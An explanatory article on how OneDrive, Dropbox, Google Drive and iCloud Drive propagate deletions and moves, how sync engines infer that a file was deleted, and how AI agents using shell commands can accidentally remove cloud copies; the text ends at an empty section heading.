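# Deleting and editing files in cloud-synced folders, and how AI agents can tell which copy is the original

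## What a synced folder is and how it differs from a backup

A synced folder is a folder on a computer that a program keeps identical to a folder on a company's servers. Dropbox, Microsoft's OneDrive, Google Drive and Apple's iCloud Drive all provide one. The program is called the sync client, and the top folder it manages is called the sync root. The client passes changes in both directions. A file saved on a laptop appears in the cloud and on the owner's other computers, and a file deleted on the laptop disappears from those places too. Carrying a change from one copy to the others is called propagating it.

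People can accidentally delete their cloud files when they try to free up disk space. Someone with a full laptop might check in a browser that every file in a large OneDrive folder of old projects has reached the cloud, then delete the folder from the laptop because "it is in the cloud anyway". OneDrive syncs the deletion and removes the cloud copy as well. In Ask Leo!'s *OneDrive Is Not Backup*, a reader who had done this complains that "the damn thing deleted the online copy", and the reply is that OneDrive had worked as intended.

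This confusion is about as old as the sync services. In *That syncing feeling*, Marshall and Tang (2012) surveyed 106 people about their use of early sync and sharing services and interviewed 19 of them at length. They found that perhaps the most common misconception about shared folders came to light when people deleted files from their own folder to save space and the files vanished for everybody. In one team, a manager who thought she was cleaning up removed a huge folder that only one colleague used. The participants were early adopters and the software has changed since, but people still make similar complaints. In *Deleting files from onedrive also deleted them from my PC?*, an anonymous user (2024) described the reverse mistake. Tired of notices that OneDrive was out of storage, this person emptied the OneDrive folder to make room in the cloud and lost the files on the PC.

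### Sync and backup

The glossary entry *backup* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines a backup as a copy of files and programs "made to facilitate recovery if necessary". Such a copy is useful because it stays the same when the original changes, whereas a sync client tries to make the copies match again, often within seconds. CTERA's product documentation page *Can I Use File Syncing as a Backup?* contrasts sync, which runs continuously and in both directions, with a backup, which should be a stable, read-only copy of the data at one point in time.

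Companies that sell backup have an interest in stressing the difference between sync and backup. Backblaze's *Understanding Cloud Backup vs. Cloud Sync* (2019) calls sync untrustworthy as a backup and recommends buying both. But Jay, a staff moderator on Dropbox's community forum, also told a customer that Dropbox is primarily a syncing service and that it passes deletions on to the website like any other change. Recycle bins and version histories narrow this difference by letting a user recover a deleted file within a retention window, which lasts a limited number of days. After that, the file is gone from every synced place.

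Product names blur the distinction. Microsoft released Windows 11 version 25H2 on 30 September 2025, and Windows Central's *Microsoft isn't deleting your Windows 11 files* reports that OneDrive Backup is now on by default for people who sign in to a new PC with a Microsoft account. Despite its name, the feature moves the Desktop, Documents and Pictures folders, where most people keep their work, into OneDrive's sync root. Dropbox has a similar feature. In the forum post *Lost files when I deleted local data*, Eleven01 described deleting a file in the Mac's Finder, outside the Dropbox folder, and losing the copy on Dropbox too. A reply said that the desktop application also syncs deletions from folders it monitors for Dropbox Backup.

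Moved folders can cause data loss even when no sync client is running. In *OneDrive shows how much Microsoft hates its users*, leith (2026) reported losing every document and picture on a computer after deleting a OneDrive folder that seemed useless, when the OneDrive application was already gone. Nobody has verified the account. Most likely, Documents and Pictures were inside the deleted folder, even though File Explorer (the Windows file manager) lists them as separate folders.

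### Five things that people call a copy

"Copy" can mean several kinds of file that behave differently when somebody deletes or edits them. In the table, "the original" means the document people regard as the real one, usually the one in the cloud.

| Kind of copy | What happens to the original if someone deletes the copy | What happens to the original if someone edits the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Synced file | The client deletes it in the cloud and on other devices | It changes to match, in the cloud and on other devices |
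| Backup | Nothing, but a means of recovering it is lost | Nothing, but the backup no longer records the earlier state |
| Cache entry | Nothing; the program fetches or rebuilds the entry when needed | Normally nothing; the program may overwrite the edit |
| Pointer file | Inside the Google Drive folder, the online document can go to the trash; a stray duplicate elsewhere has no effect | The document's text stays the same, but the link may break |
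| Independent download | Nothing | Nothing; there are now two differing versions |

A cache is data that a program stores nearby for speed and can get again from somewhere else. macOS treats its disk caches as "optional extras", in the words of The Eclectic Light Company's *Caches and purging in macOS Tahoe* (2026), and may purge them when it needs space. Someone who deletes a synced folder to free disk space is in effect treating it as a cache. The mistake is somewhat understandable, since Marshall and Tang also describe the Dropbox folder as a local cache of a cloud repository. Their description is accurate for reading, because the client can fetch a missing file again, but not for deletion, because when someone deletes a file from the folder, the client deletes it from the repository too.

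Pointer files come mostly from Google. A Google Docs document isn't stored as an ordinary file, so Google's desktop program puts a small file with an extension such as .gdoc, .gsheet or .gslides in the folder, and opening that file opens the document in a web browser. Office Watch's *Google Drive problems for Google documents* shows one opened in a text editor. It contained a web address and an identifier, about 1 KB in all, and none of the document's text. Google warns administrators that third-party sync clients cannot back up, upload or copy these files. Even if a backup program does copy one, the copy is of little use. The forum post *Files with .gsheet or .gdoc extensions* describes a user who backs up the pointer to an external drive, later deletes the Google document and empties the trash, then restores the pointer and finds that it no longer opens the document.

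An independent download is a file that a sync client no longer connects to the original, such as one saved from the website to a folder outside the sync root. The copy's location matters more than how it was made, because a duplicate inside the sync root is also synced. One of Marshall and Tang's interviewees realized this while discussing photographs she shared with her brother. He could delete them from her disk at any time, so she had to copy a photograph out of Dropbox to be sure of keeping it.

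She had to copy it, and dragging may move it instead. Another interviewee dragged a colleague's finished dissertation from a shared Dropbox folder to his own desktop, which moved the file. He saw it disappear from the shared folder, where the rest of the examining committee needed it, so he hurriedly dragged it back and used copy and paste. Microsoft and Apple describe the same effect today for files that a user moves out of OneDrive or iCloud Drive.

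### Placeholders, downloaded files and pinned files

Early sync clients kept a full copy of everything on each computer. Current clients often do not, and a synced file can be in one of three states.

A placeholder is an entry with a name and a size whose content is only in the cloud. Microsoft calls it online-only in OneDrive, and Apple calls it dataless. When a program opens a placeholder, the system downloads the content, which Microsoft calls hydrating and Apple calls materializing. The downloaded file then opens without a connection until something removes its content from the device. A pinned file is one the user has marked to stay downloaded, with "Always keep on this device" in OneDrive or "Keep Downloaded" in iCloud Drive.

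Microsoft's *Save disk space with OneDrive Files On-Demand for Windows* lists the icons that show these states in File Explorer: a blue cloud for a placeholder, a green check mark for a downloaded file, and a green circle with a white check mark for a pinned one. Files On-Demand has been on by default since OneDrive build 23.066, and files that arrive from other devices start as placeholders unless the user has pinned the folder. Google Drive can either mirror files, which keeps every file both on the disk and in the cloud, or stream them, which uses disk space only for files that are in use or that the user opens often. In either mode, changes on one device "reflect everywhere", according to Google's *Stream & mirror files with Drive for desktop*.

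Evicting a file frees disk space by removing its local content while keeping the placeholder and the cloud copy. OneDrive's menu command for this is "Free up space", and in Apple's *Work with folders and files in iCloud Drive* it is "Remove Download". The system also evicts files by itself when space runs short, so a document that was on the disk last week may be a placeholder today. Changes still waiting to sync might exist nowhere else, and Apple's *Synchronizing the File Provider Extension*, a guide for developers of sync clients, states that the system does not evict an item with such changes.

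Eviction and deletion are easy to confuse because they free about the same amount of disk space when the file is fully downloaded. On Windows a placeholder takes up 1 KB, so deleting it frees almost no space, yet OneDrive then removes the file from the cloud and from every device. The warnings do not always make this clear. In Anonymous (2023), *How can deleting a OneDrive online folder...*, a user quotes a warning that deleting an online-only folder "permanently removes it from your PC" and asks what there was on the PC to remove.

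Placeholders can also leave gaps in a computer's backup. Backblaze's computer backup covers files from sync services only while their data is on the computer. A placeholder's content is only in the cloud, so a laptop can have a working backup that lacks the content of most of its OneDrive folder.

### Why an AI agent misses the cues

An AI agent here is a language model with tools for running commands and changing files on somebody's computer. It usually works with file paths and the text that shell commands print, but most signs that a folder is synced appear in the graphical interface. According to Microsoft's documentation for the Cloud Files API, the Windows interface on which sync clients can build, File Explorer shows the state icons, the menu commands for downloading a file's contents (hydration) and the cloud service's branded entry. Notices of unexpected downloads appear as pop-ups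 on the desktop. In the Command Prompt, a placeholder opens like any other file.

That compatibility is deliberate and keeps old programs working, but it causes two problems for an agent. First, reading files can have side effects. A command that searches the text of every file in a folder can download all of them and fill the disk that the agent was meant to clear. Second, an ordinary listing such as `ls -l` shows a file's nominal size, so a 4 GB video that occupies 1 KB on disk appears to take up 4 GB. An agent trying to free space may therefore delete the video, which removes it from the cloud but frees almost no space on the disk.

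The warnings shown before or after a deletion are also meant for a person at a screen. A 2021 Microsoft notice, reproduced by Petri, describes a reminder that deleted files disappear from OneDrive everywhere. It appears after a first deletion and keeps returning until the user permanently dismisses it, and an administrator can turn it off. Floare (2024), in *OneDrive will make it harder for you to accidentally delete files*, quotes Microsoft's roadmap on a later confirmation that appears when a user deletes shared items from File Explorer while OneDrive is running. Very large deletions trigger another prompt. In Kai-H (2026), *OneDrive asks to "Delete these 13888 items?"*, a moderator on Microsoft's forum acknowledges that the OneDrive application has no convenient list of all pending deletions with their full paths. To delete a shared item on a Mac, the user drags it to the Trash and then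 clicks Delete, according to Apple's *Delete shared folders or files in iCloud Drive*.

An agent that runs `rm`, the standard deletion command on macOS and Linux, bypasses the file manager, and the command normally prints nothing when it succeeds. If a OneDrive prompt appears on the desktop, its text is not included in the command's output. Agents that operate a computer through screenshots can see the icons and dialogs, but only while the right window is open.

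There is some evidence that such cues matter to people. When Marshall and Tang did their interviews, Google Docs displayed "Remove from my Documents list?" if a user tried to delete someone else's file, and "Trash for everyone" if the file was the user's own. One interviewee who used Google Docs explained almost correctly what deletion does. Dropbox gave no cue beyond the usual behaviour of the file browser, and its users were considerably more confused. This evidence comes from interviews with people, not from a controlled comparison or tests of AI agents. The man with the dissertation corrected his mistake because he saw the icon vanish from the shared folder, a cue that an agent moving the same file with a shell command would not have.

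A program can sometimes tell that a file is a placeholder by reading its attributes, the technical flags that the file system stores with it. Windows can present a placeholder to a program as "exposed", with these flags visible, or "disguised" as a normal file. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which is usual. According to the page on the Cloud Files API, Windows hides one flag that can reveal a placeholder, the reparse point, from all applications except sync clients and programs in the Windows system folder. But according to *RtlSetThreadPlaceholderCompatibilityMode function (ntifs.h)*, a Microsoft reference page for programmers, most applications see exposed placeholders by default. The Command Prompt is in the system folder, while a Python interpreter that an agent starts usually is not, so the two could show different attributes for the same file.

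## How a sync client decides that a missing file was deleted

When an agent runs `rm` in a synced folder, the sync client can detect that a file in the cloud has no counterpart on the computer, but not why. The client should download the file if somebody added it to the cloud through the website or from another computer, but delete it from the cloud if somebody deleted it from this computer.

Comparing the current contents of two folders doesn't show whether a missing file was deleted from one or added to the other. Balasubramaniam and Pierce (1998), in *What is a File Synchronizer?*, call this the insert/delete ambiguity, and it was already a classic problem when they wrote. In their example, two computers start with the same folder, which contains files a and b. Someone adds a file c on the first computer, and someone deletes a on the second. The first computer now has a, b and c, and the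 second has only b. The sync client should delete a from the first computer and copy c to the second, but both files are present on the first and missing from the second, so it needs some record of the past to tell them apart.

### Three trees and eight cases

Dropbox published its solution in 2020, after rewriting its sync engine, the part of the client that works out what to upload, download and delete. Goldberg (2020), in *Testing sync at Dropbox*, describes three records of files and folders, which Dropbox calls trees:

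- The Remote Tree is the latest state of the user's files in the cloud.
- The Local Tree is the state of the disk when the client last observed it.
- The Synced Tree is the last agreed state, meaning what both sides looked like when they last matched.

The Synced Tree serves the same purpose as a merge base in version control, which is a common ancestor used to tell which side changed. If the Local Tree differs from the Synced Tree, something changed on the computer, and if the Remote Tree differs from it, something changed in the cloud.

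In Goldberg's example, the Local and Synced Trees both contain the folders /foo and /baz and the file /foo/bar. The Remote Tree contains these and another file, /foo/fum. Because the Synced Tree has no entry for /foo/fum, the file must be new in the cloud, and the client downloads it. If the Synced Tree did have an entry for it and the other two trees were unchanged, that would mean the user had deleted /foo/fum locally, and the client would delete it from the cloud.

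A Dropbox patent describes the comparisons in more detail, though the released software may work differently. According to *Updating a local tree for a client synchronization service*, a file that is in the sync tree but missing from one of the other trees was deleted on that side. A file in one of the other trees but not in the sync tree is an addition. With three trees, eight combinations of present and absent are possible.

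| In the cloud | On the disk | In the last agreed state | What happened | What the client does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | There is no such file | Nothing |
| Yes | No | No | Someone added it in the cloud | Downloads it |
| No | Yes | No | Someone added it on the computer | Uploads it |
| Yes | Yes | No | Both sides added a file with this name | Records agreement if the contents match; otherwise keeps both and renames one |
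| No | No | Yes | Both sides deleted it | Removes its entry from the record |
| Yes | No | Yes | Someone deleted it on the computer | Deletes it in the cloud |
| No | Yes | Yes | Someone deleted it in the cloud | Deletes it from the disk |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody deleted it | Checks whether either side edited or moved it |

The sixth row applies when an agent deletes a "local copy". The client treats the file as deleted because it is missing from the disk but listed in the last agreed state. The client does not need to have observed the `rm` command, and it has no information about what the agent intended.

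The three trees are Dropbox's design, and other companies may store the information differently. But any client that syncs deletions in both directions must keep some record of the earlier state or a log of what users did. Otherwise, it can't determine whether a file that exists on only one side was added there or deleted from the other.

### When one side edits a file and the other deletes it

The table covers only whether a file exists. To detect edits, the client in the patent compares what it has stored about the file, such as its size, modification time and hash (a short code computed from the content, which changes when the content does). The client copies an edit from one side to the other if the other side hasn't changed. If both sides have changed, it needs further rules.

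In *Mysteries of Dropbox*, Hughes, Pierce and colleagues (2016) worked out Dropbox's rules by testing it from the outside. In their model of its intended behaviour, when an edit conflicts with a deletion, the edit is kept.

| Change in the cloud | Change on the disk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edited | Deleted | The edited file returns to the disk |
| Deleted | Edited | The edited file returns to the cloud |
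| Edited | Edited to the same content | Both sides agree, and there is no conflict |
| Edited | Edited to different content | One version keeps the name and the client saves the other as a conflict file |

The researchers had not expected an edit to override the deletion. Their first model treated a deletion like any other change, and a test failed because a file deleted on one computer came back with content from another. They judged this a sensible design decision and changed the model. A user can delete an unwanted file again but may be unable to reconstruct a lost edit.

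Suppose an agent clearing space on a laptop runs `rm` on three files in a Dropbox folder. The last agreed state has version 1 of each. A colleague has just edited one of the files, plan.docx, on another computer, and the new version has reached the cloud but not the laptop.

| File | Remote Tree | Local Tree | Synced Tree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| budget.xlsx | Version 1 | Missing | Version 1 | The client deletes it in the cloud |
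| notes.txt | Version 1 | Missing | Version 1 | The client deletes it in the cloud |
| plan.docx | Version 2 | Missing | Version 1 | The client downloads version 2 |

The agent sees all three files disappear, and a little later plan.docx returns. It might conclude that the first `rm` failed and run it again. By then the client has recorded version 2 in the Synced Tree, so it treats the second deletion as an ordinary one and removes the colleague's work from the cloud. The client would also have deleted plan.docx along with the other two files if the edit had reached the laptop a minute before the first `rm`. The rule protects only edits that the deleting computer has not yet received, and the output of `rm` doesn't show whether there are any.

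### Moves that look like deletions

A moved file is missing from its old location, so a client that identifies files by their paths has trouble telling a move from a deletion. Dropbox's old engine, Sync Engine Classic, identified files this way and recorded a move as a deletion at the old path and an addition at the new one. Moving a folder of 5,000 files therefore produced about 5,000 deletions and 5,000 additions. Until all of these finished, a user could see part of the folder in each location.

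*Rewriting the heart of our sync engine* (Jayakar, 2020) describes what can go wrong when a sync client treats a move as a deletion and an addition. If a brief network fault lets the deletion through but not the addition, the file disappears from the server and from the user's other devices, although the user only moved it.

The new engine, Nucleus, gives every file and folder an identifier that stays the same when its name or location changes. Moving a file or folder therefore updates only one record, however many files the folder contains, and the client performs the move as a single step. Dropbox's tests check that a moved folder appears in exactly one place.

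Even if the client's own records include file identifiers, the operating system may still report a move as a deletion followed by an addition. According to the patent, the client might scan the old location long before it reaches the new one. Rather than wait to learn whether the file was moved, the client can look up its current location through the operating system using the inode, a number that identifies a file in the file system regardless of its path. If the file no longer exists, the client records a deletion. If the file is elsewhere in the synced folder, the client waits for the matching addition and records a move.

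If the file is now outside the synced folder, the client stops tracking it and removes it from the Local Tree. The file's entry is still in the Remote and Synced Trees, so by the rules in the table the client deletes the cloud copy. This happened to the examiner who dragged a dissertation to his desktop. An agent that archives old projects by running `mv` to a folder outside the sync root also causes the client to delete the cloud copies, even though the files are still on the disk.

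### Deletions made while the client is off

A deletion made offline may not stay on the computer where it was made, because sync clients are built for computers that disconnect and reconnect. Jayakar notes that clients may be offline for long periods, and that lost connections, an anomaly for many distributed systems, are "standard operation" for Dropbox.

The client does not need to be running when the deletion happens. The patent describes a crawl at start-up, in which the client compares the folder on the disk with the Local Tree to find what changed while it was off. If an agent deleted a file in the meantime, the client finds it missing and updates the Local Tree. The Local Tree now differs from the Synced Tree, and the client sends the deletion to the cloud.

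Pausing sync should have the same effect in this design, since the difference between the trees remains until the client acts on it. An agent that turns off the network, pauses sync or quits the client before deleting files only postpones their deletion in the cloud. The delay leaves some time to notice a mistake. If someone puts the same files back before the client resumes, the client should have no deletion to send.

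Once the client resumes, it may send deletions first. The patent suggests that a client could rank deletions ahead of additions, to free storage before new files arrive, and deletions of large files ahead of deletions of small ones. Such a client would send an agent's mistaken deletions before uploading any new work.

### When a whole folder seems to be missing

Because the client infers deletion from absence, anything that makes files seem absent can look like a user deleting them. Suppose the synced folder is on an external disk. If someone unplugs the disk and an empty folder remains at the same path, a start-up crawl finds no files there, and every file that was in sync now fits the sixth row of the table. An empty folder left by a failed migration or a faulty script has the same effect. The disk example is an inference from how the crawl works. A client can guard against this problem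 by checking that the disk and the original sync root are present before it compares anything.

The patent's consistency checks are of limited help here. One prevents the client from removing a folder from the Local Tree while the tree still lists files in that folder, so the client must first detect a deletion for each file. This stops the client from acting on only part of a change. In an emptied folder, however, every file is missing, so the check passes.

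Dropbox's client once caused a false mass deletion. PetaPixel's *A Cautionary Tale* (2014) describes a user who found many photo folders still in place but empty. Dropbox support traced the loss to the deletion of 8,343 files, logged on 29 April 2014. The user had been using Selective Sync, a setting that keeps chosen folders in the cloud but off a particular computer. By the user's reconstruction, the client removed the local files before sending the new setting to the server. If the client crashed or someone killed it between those steps, the files were gone from the disk with no record of why.

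That reconstruction comes from a user, not Dropbox's engineers, but the company did confirm a bug of this kind. Engadget's *Dropbox bug wipes some users' files from the cloud* (October 2014) reported that some older versions of the desktop application had deleted the files of people who turned on Selective Sync, typically after a crash or forced reboot. Dropbox restored files where it could, released corrected versions and blocked the old ones. The users had asked to remove only the local copies, which is close to what people now ask an agent to do when they want to free disk space.

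### What a correct synchronizer should do

For a long time, the makers of sync software did not say precisely what their programs would do in such cases. Balasubramaniam and Pierce tried to fix this with a mathematical specification. They treat a file system as a function that assigns a value to every path. The value is a file's content, a marker for a folder, or the symbol ⊥, which means nothing is there. Deleting a file changes the value of its path to ⊥.

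Let A and B be the current states of two copies that were identical after the last sync. A path is "dirty" in A if it may have changed there since then. The part of the program that detects changes may mark an unchanged path as dirty, but it must never miss a path that did change. The specification then has four rules:

- If A(p) = B(p), leave both copies as they are.
- If p is not dirty in A, make A match B at p and everywhere below it.
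- If p is not dirty in B, make B match A at p and everywhere below it.
- If p is dirty in both and A(p) ≠ B(p), leave both copies as they are and treat the difference as a conflict.

The rules apply only to paths whose parent folders exist on both sides. Balasubramaniam and Pierce prove that at most one outcome can satisfy the rules and that their algorithm always produces it, so for any starting point, the rules determine which files the program deletes.

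Under the second and third rules, the program applies a deletion on one side to the other. If someone deletes a folder in B and nobody has touched it in A, the program deletes the folder and everything in it from A. If someone has edited even one file inside the folder in A, the folder is dirty on both sides, and under the fourth rule the program leaves all of it alone. This is more cautious than Dropbox's handling of a single file, which automatically keeps the edit. The caution is practical in Balasubramaniam and Pierce's model because a user starts each sync and is there to resolve conflicts.

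The rules depend on detecting changes correctly. On Unix, renaming a file does not update its modification time. If a user renames `a` to `b`, replacing an older `b`, a program that checks only modification times will miss the change to `b`. On the other computer, it will delete `a` without creating the new `b`. Storing inode numbers as well as times prevents this error. Wrongly marking a file as changed is much less harmful, because the worst result is a reported conflict.

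Balasubramaniam and Pierce tried existing products and found that some did not behave as described. In Microsoft's Briefcase, which came with Windows 95, they deleted a folder on one side and edited a file inside it on the other. Briefcase reported nothing to update. After they added another file to the folder, Briefcase recreated the deleted folder and copied the new file into it, but left out the edited one. In a trial version of PowerMerge, a Macintosh program, a file deleted on one side came back at the next sync. These products are long obsolete, but they show that products with similar descriptions can handle deletions quite differently.

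### Testing real services from the outside

Dropbox and its competitors sync at times the user does not choose, which makes them harder to specify and test. Hughes, Pierce and colleagues built what they describe as the first formal, testable model of such a service. The model covers a single file that programs can read, write or delete, and it represents deletion as writing the value "missing".

Hughes and colleagues ran the client on a laptop and several virtual machines, usually three, and used a tool called QuickCheck to generate random sequences of operations. Because they could not see when the service uploaded or downloaded anything, they checked for each test whether any order of uploads and downloads could explain what they had observed on the machines. If none could, the test failed, and QuickCheck looked for a shorter sequence that failed in the same way.

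Tests of Dropbox showed that deleted files could come back when nobody else had changed them. In one test, described in the slides of an earlier talk, *Mysteries of Dropbox* (Pierce, Hughes and Arts, 2014), a program wrote a file, waited three quarters of a second, deleted it, waited as long again, and found the file back in the folder. The later paper reports that such a file stayed there permanently. In another test, a file created on one computer and deleted on a second disappeared at first, then reappeared once the machines had finished syncing.

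The worst result was data loss, which could happen when a program overwrote a file very soon after the client had downloaded it. The Dropbox client sometimes failed to detect the change, so the new content stayed on that one computer, and a later edit from elsewhere replaced it without creating a conflict file. Dropbox reproduced these problems and said it was developing fixes. It did not believe they had occurred outside the lab, because data loss required the local edit to fall within the same second as the remote change and leave the file's size unchanged.

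A script or an agent could meet those conditions more easily than a person typing, because a program can respond to a new file within milliseconds, and replacing one digit in a configuration file leaves its size the same. Rapid automated edits are therefore a reason for care, but Dropbox has since replaced the engine, so current versions may no longer have the fault.

ownCloud, an open-source service, also lost changes. Its client compared only a file's length and its modification time, which it recorded to the nearest second, so it missed a second edit of equal length within the same second. It also deleted newly created folders when the researchers had just deleted folders with the same names, possibly because it applied the two operations in the wrong order. Google Drive behaved as expected in the tests. The researchers mentioned OneDrive only as a service to which their model should apply,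 and they did not test iCloud Drive.

They also had trouble telling when a sync had finished. The services slowed down when files changed quickly, and their status icons were often wrong because the client had recorded the wrong state. A green check mark therefore gives an agent some evidence, but not proof, that a file is in sync.

### How Dropbox tests its new engine

Dropbox designed Nucleus from the start so that engineers could test it with random cases. According to Goldberg, the company runs tens of millions of random tests every night. Each test starts from a recorded number, the seed, that determines all its random choices, so engineers can repeat any failure exactly.

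CanopyCheck tests the planner, the component that compares the three trees and chooses the operations. It generates one random tree and alters it at random to produce the other two, because three unrelated trees would share hardly any files and so would never test deletions, edits or moves. CanopyCheck then gets a batch of operations from the planner, shuffles them, and updates the trees as if each had succeeded. It repeats this until the planner has no more operations to give, or stops after 200 rounds and reports a probable endless loop.

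At the end, all three trees must be equal, which is Dropbox's definition of being in sync. Goldberg points out that a planner could meet this requirement by deleting everything on the disk and in the cloud, which would leave three empty trees. CanopyCheck therefore also requires that any file that starts out only in the Remote Tree or only in the Local Tree be in all three trees at the end. Another condition keeps a newly added local file downloaded unless someone moves it into an online-only folder, so that the planner does not evict it too early.

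These conditions protect new files that have not yet synced, but not a synced file that an agent has removed by mistake. An engine that passes all of these tests can still delete that file from the cloud, which is the correct result because the file is still in the Remote and Synced Trees.

A second system, Trinity, tests the whole engine for timing errors. In Goldberg's example, Ada deletes a file in a shared folder, and Grace's client receives the deletion just as Grace writes new data to the same file. A faulty client would delete the file and destroy her edit. Trinity searches for such cases by changing files on both sides while the engine is working, reordering the server's responses, and simulating disk errors, network failures and crashes.

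To do this quickly, Trinity replaces the real disk and server with simulated ones, which can behave differently from the originals. Dropbox also runs Trinity on real file systems, at about a tenth of the speed. A separate test suite, Heirloom, connects to a real Dropbox server and is about 100 times slower than Trinity. A simulated crash could expose a mistake in the order of steps, such as the one the Selective Sync user suspected. But Trinity cannot restart a real computer mid-test, so it cannot confirm that the client's records have reached the disk before the power fails.

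## What deleting, moving and unlinking do in OneDrive, Dropbox, Google Drive and iCloud Drive

All four services propagate deletions, but they also let users remove a file from one computer and keep it in the cloud. In the table, "everywhere" means on the computer, in the cloud and on the user's other synced devices. "Likely" marks an inference from how the service works. The companies change these behaviours fairly often, so each date shows when the source supported the entry. The sources are the companies' documentation or, for Dropbox, a staff answer or a university's help page. The iCloud Drive entries have no dates, so anyone relying on them should check them against their version of macOS.

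| Action | OneDrive | Dropbox | Google Drive | iCloud Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a downloaded file | Deletes it everywhere (September 2026) | Deletes it everywhere (about 2022) | Deletes it everywhere (March 2026) | Deletes it everywhere |
| Deleting a placeholder | Deletes it everywhere (September 2026) | Likely deletes it everywhere | Deletes it everywhere when streaming; mirroring has no placeholders (March 2026) | Likely deletes it everywhere |
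| Evicting a file | Removes only the local content (September 2026) | Removes only the local content (September 2026) | Likely removes only the local content when streaming; impossible when mirroring, which keeps every file on the disk (March 2026) | Removes only the local content |
| Excluding a folder from sync | Removes it from this computer only (December 2025) | Removes it from this computer only (September 2026) | Mirroring keeps all of My Drive on the disk, so streaming is the alternative (March 2026) | Likely impossible for a single folder |
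| Moving a file out of the sync root | Keeps it in the new location, downloading it first if necessary, and removes it from the cloud and other devices (September 2026) | Likely keeps it in the new location and removes it from the cloud and other devices | Likely the same as Dropbox | Keeps it in the new location and removes it from the cloud and other devices |
| Unlinking the account | Leaves the cloud copy (June 2026); likely leaves downloaded files on the disk | Likely leaves the cloud copy and downloaded files | Leaves the cloud copy; removes offline files from the computer when streaming (May 2026); likely leaves them when mirroring | Likely leaves the cloud copy; local files may go |
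| Uninstalling the client | Same as unlinking (June 2026) | Likely the same as unlinking | Same as unlinking, because Google has users disconnect the account first (May 2026) | Does not apply on a Mac, where iCloud Drive is part of the system |

Deleting a file or moving it out of the sync root removes the cloud copy, but evicting it (removing only the local download), excluding its folder from sync or unlinking the account does not. The commands an AI agent would normally use, `rm` and `mv`, can therefore remove the cloud copy, while the actions that keep it mostly require the sync client's own menus and settings.

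### Deleting and moving files in OneDrive

Deleting a placeholder in OneDrive has the same effect on the cloud as deleting a downloaded file. According to Microsoft in September 2026, both go to the recycle bin on the OneDrive website, but only the downloaded file also goes to the computer's own recycle bin. If an agent deletes a downloaded file with `rm`, the file normally bypasses the local bin.

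Deleting a file in the cloud also deletes it from synced computers. Microsoft's *OneDrive* (2026), a notice to administrators, announced a change for May 2026. When someone deletes a file on the website or on another device, OneDrive now removes the downloaded copy from the disk without putting it in the local Recycle Bin or Trash. An agent that tidies OneDrive through a browser can therefore remove files from the user's laptop without leaving copies in the laptop's bin.

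Users can safely move placeholders within one account's OneDrive folder. When they move a placeholder out of that folder, OneDrive downloads the file to the new location and removes it from the cloud. Suppose an agent needs to free space on a laptop and finds 40 GB of old projects in OneDrive, all placeholders. It moves them to `C:\Archive`, thinking this is safer than deleting them. OneDrive then downloads all 40 GB, leaving the laptop with less free space than before, and the projects disappear from the cloud and the user's other computers.

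Moving a file out of the OneDrive folder is the right way to keep it on the computer but not in OneDrive, and Microsoft recommends this in undated instructions. Copying the file instead keeps it in both places. Microsoft also warns in those instructions that deleting a shared item deletes it for everyone. Moving a shared file out probably removes it for the other people too, since it also removes the file from OneDrive.

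A user can remove a whole folder from one computer by unchecking it under "Choose folders" in OneDrive's settings. Microsoft's *Choose which OneDrive folders to sync to your computer* explained in December 2025 that OneDrive then takes the folder off that computer but keeps it and its contents online. The setting applies to one account on one computer, so other devices keep the folder. Users can't uncheck the Personal Vault, a protected folder within OneDrive, or Desktop, Documents and Pictures, where many people keep most of their files.

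"Choose folders" also can't stop a new local folder inside the sync root from uploading, because it covers only folders already in OneDrive. Microsoft's 2026 slide presentation *From Start to Sync* lists "Ignoring Folders from Sync" as coming soon. The name suggests that this feature would prevent such uploads, but until it arrives, an agent that needs a private working folder should create it outside OneDrive.

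### Unlinking and uninstalling OneDrive

A user who no longer wants OneDrive on a computer can unlink the account or uninstall the application. Microsoft said in June 2026 that neither step causes users to lose files or data, and that they can always get their files by signing in to the OneDrive website.

That assurance applies only to the cloud copies. Some files may not remain usable on the computer, particularly placeholders, whose content was never stored there. Any edit the client had not yet uploaded will also be missing from the website. A user who wants a complete local copy after unlinking should therefore download the files and let all uploads finish first.

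After a user unlinks OneDrive, deleting a file from the old OneDrive folder should affect only that computer, because no client connects the folder to the account. The usual advice to "unlink OneDrive, then delete the folder" relies on this. If the user deletes the folder first, the client syncs the deletions to the cloud, and unlinking afterwards does not bring the files back.

### Folder backup, or Known Folder Move

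Folder backup, which Microsoft also calls Known Folder Move, changes the paths of the user's main folders. For example, `C:\Users\Ana\Documents` might become `C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\Documents`. The Desktop and Pictures paths change in the same way, and Music and Videos are optional.

File Explorer shows an entry called Documents whether or not the folder has moved. According to Ask Leo!'s *Deleted Files Are Removed Everywhere*, deleting a file from Documents on one machine also deletes it online and from the user's other machines if the feature is on. If the feature is off, the file disappears only from that machine. An instruction such as "delete the old reports in Documents" can therefore have different effects on two computers that look identical.

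The move can also leave two folders with the same name. Microsoft says users may find the original location empty and their files in a folder with the same name inside OneDrive. This is in its troubleshooting advice for an error that occurs when an organization's policy prevents users from redirecting these folders. An agent that finds both folders might mistake the one in OneDrive for a redundant backup and delete it, even though the other folder is empty.

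Microsoft has changed its description of what happens when you turn folder backup off at least twice. The earliest version below comes from the September 2024 text of *Back up your folders with OneDrive*, the next from Microsoft a year later, and the latest from the October 2026 text of the same article.

| Date of the instructions | What OneDrive does when a Windows user stops backing up a folder | If the folder contains placeholders |
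|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Lets the user continue the backup, keep the files in OneDrive only, or move them back to the computer's own folder | Gives no choice, and the files stay in OneDrive |
| September 2025 | Leaves the files in OneDrive; the user can drag them back by hand | The files stay in OneDrive |
| October 2026 | Lets the user keep the files only in OneDrive or only on the PC | Cannot move some files until the user marks them "Always keep on this device" |

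The differences may partly reflect gradual rollouts, in which users with different versions see different dialogs. Windows Central also reports that OneDrive can now move the files back automatically, which users previously had to do by hand.

Neither of the 2026 choices keeps a file both on the computer and in OneDrive. "Keep the files only on my PC" removes them from OneDrive, so other computers that sync the same folders should lose them too. "Keep the files only in OneDrive" removes them "from your computer", according to the current text. The 2024 text described that choice as keeping the files in the OneDrive folder but not in the computer's own folder. In that case, they could still take up space on the same disk. An agent should check the OneDrive folder before telling the user that the files are gone from the computer or that turning off the backup has freed space.

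OneNote notebooks are an exception. They are cloud-based, and OneDrive reports an error if the user tries to move them back to the computer by stopping the backup.

### Jason Pargin's complaint

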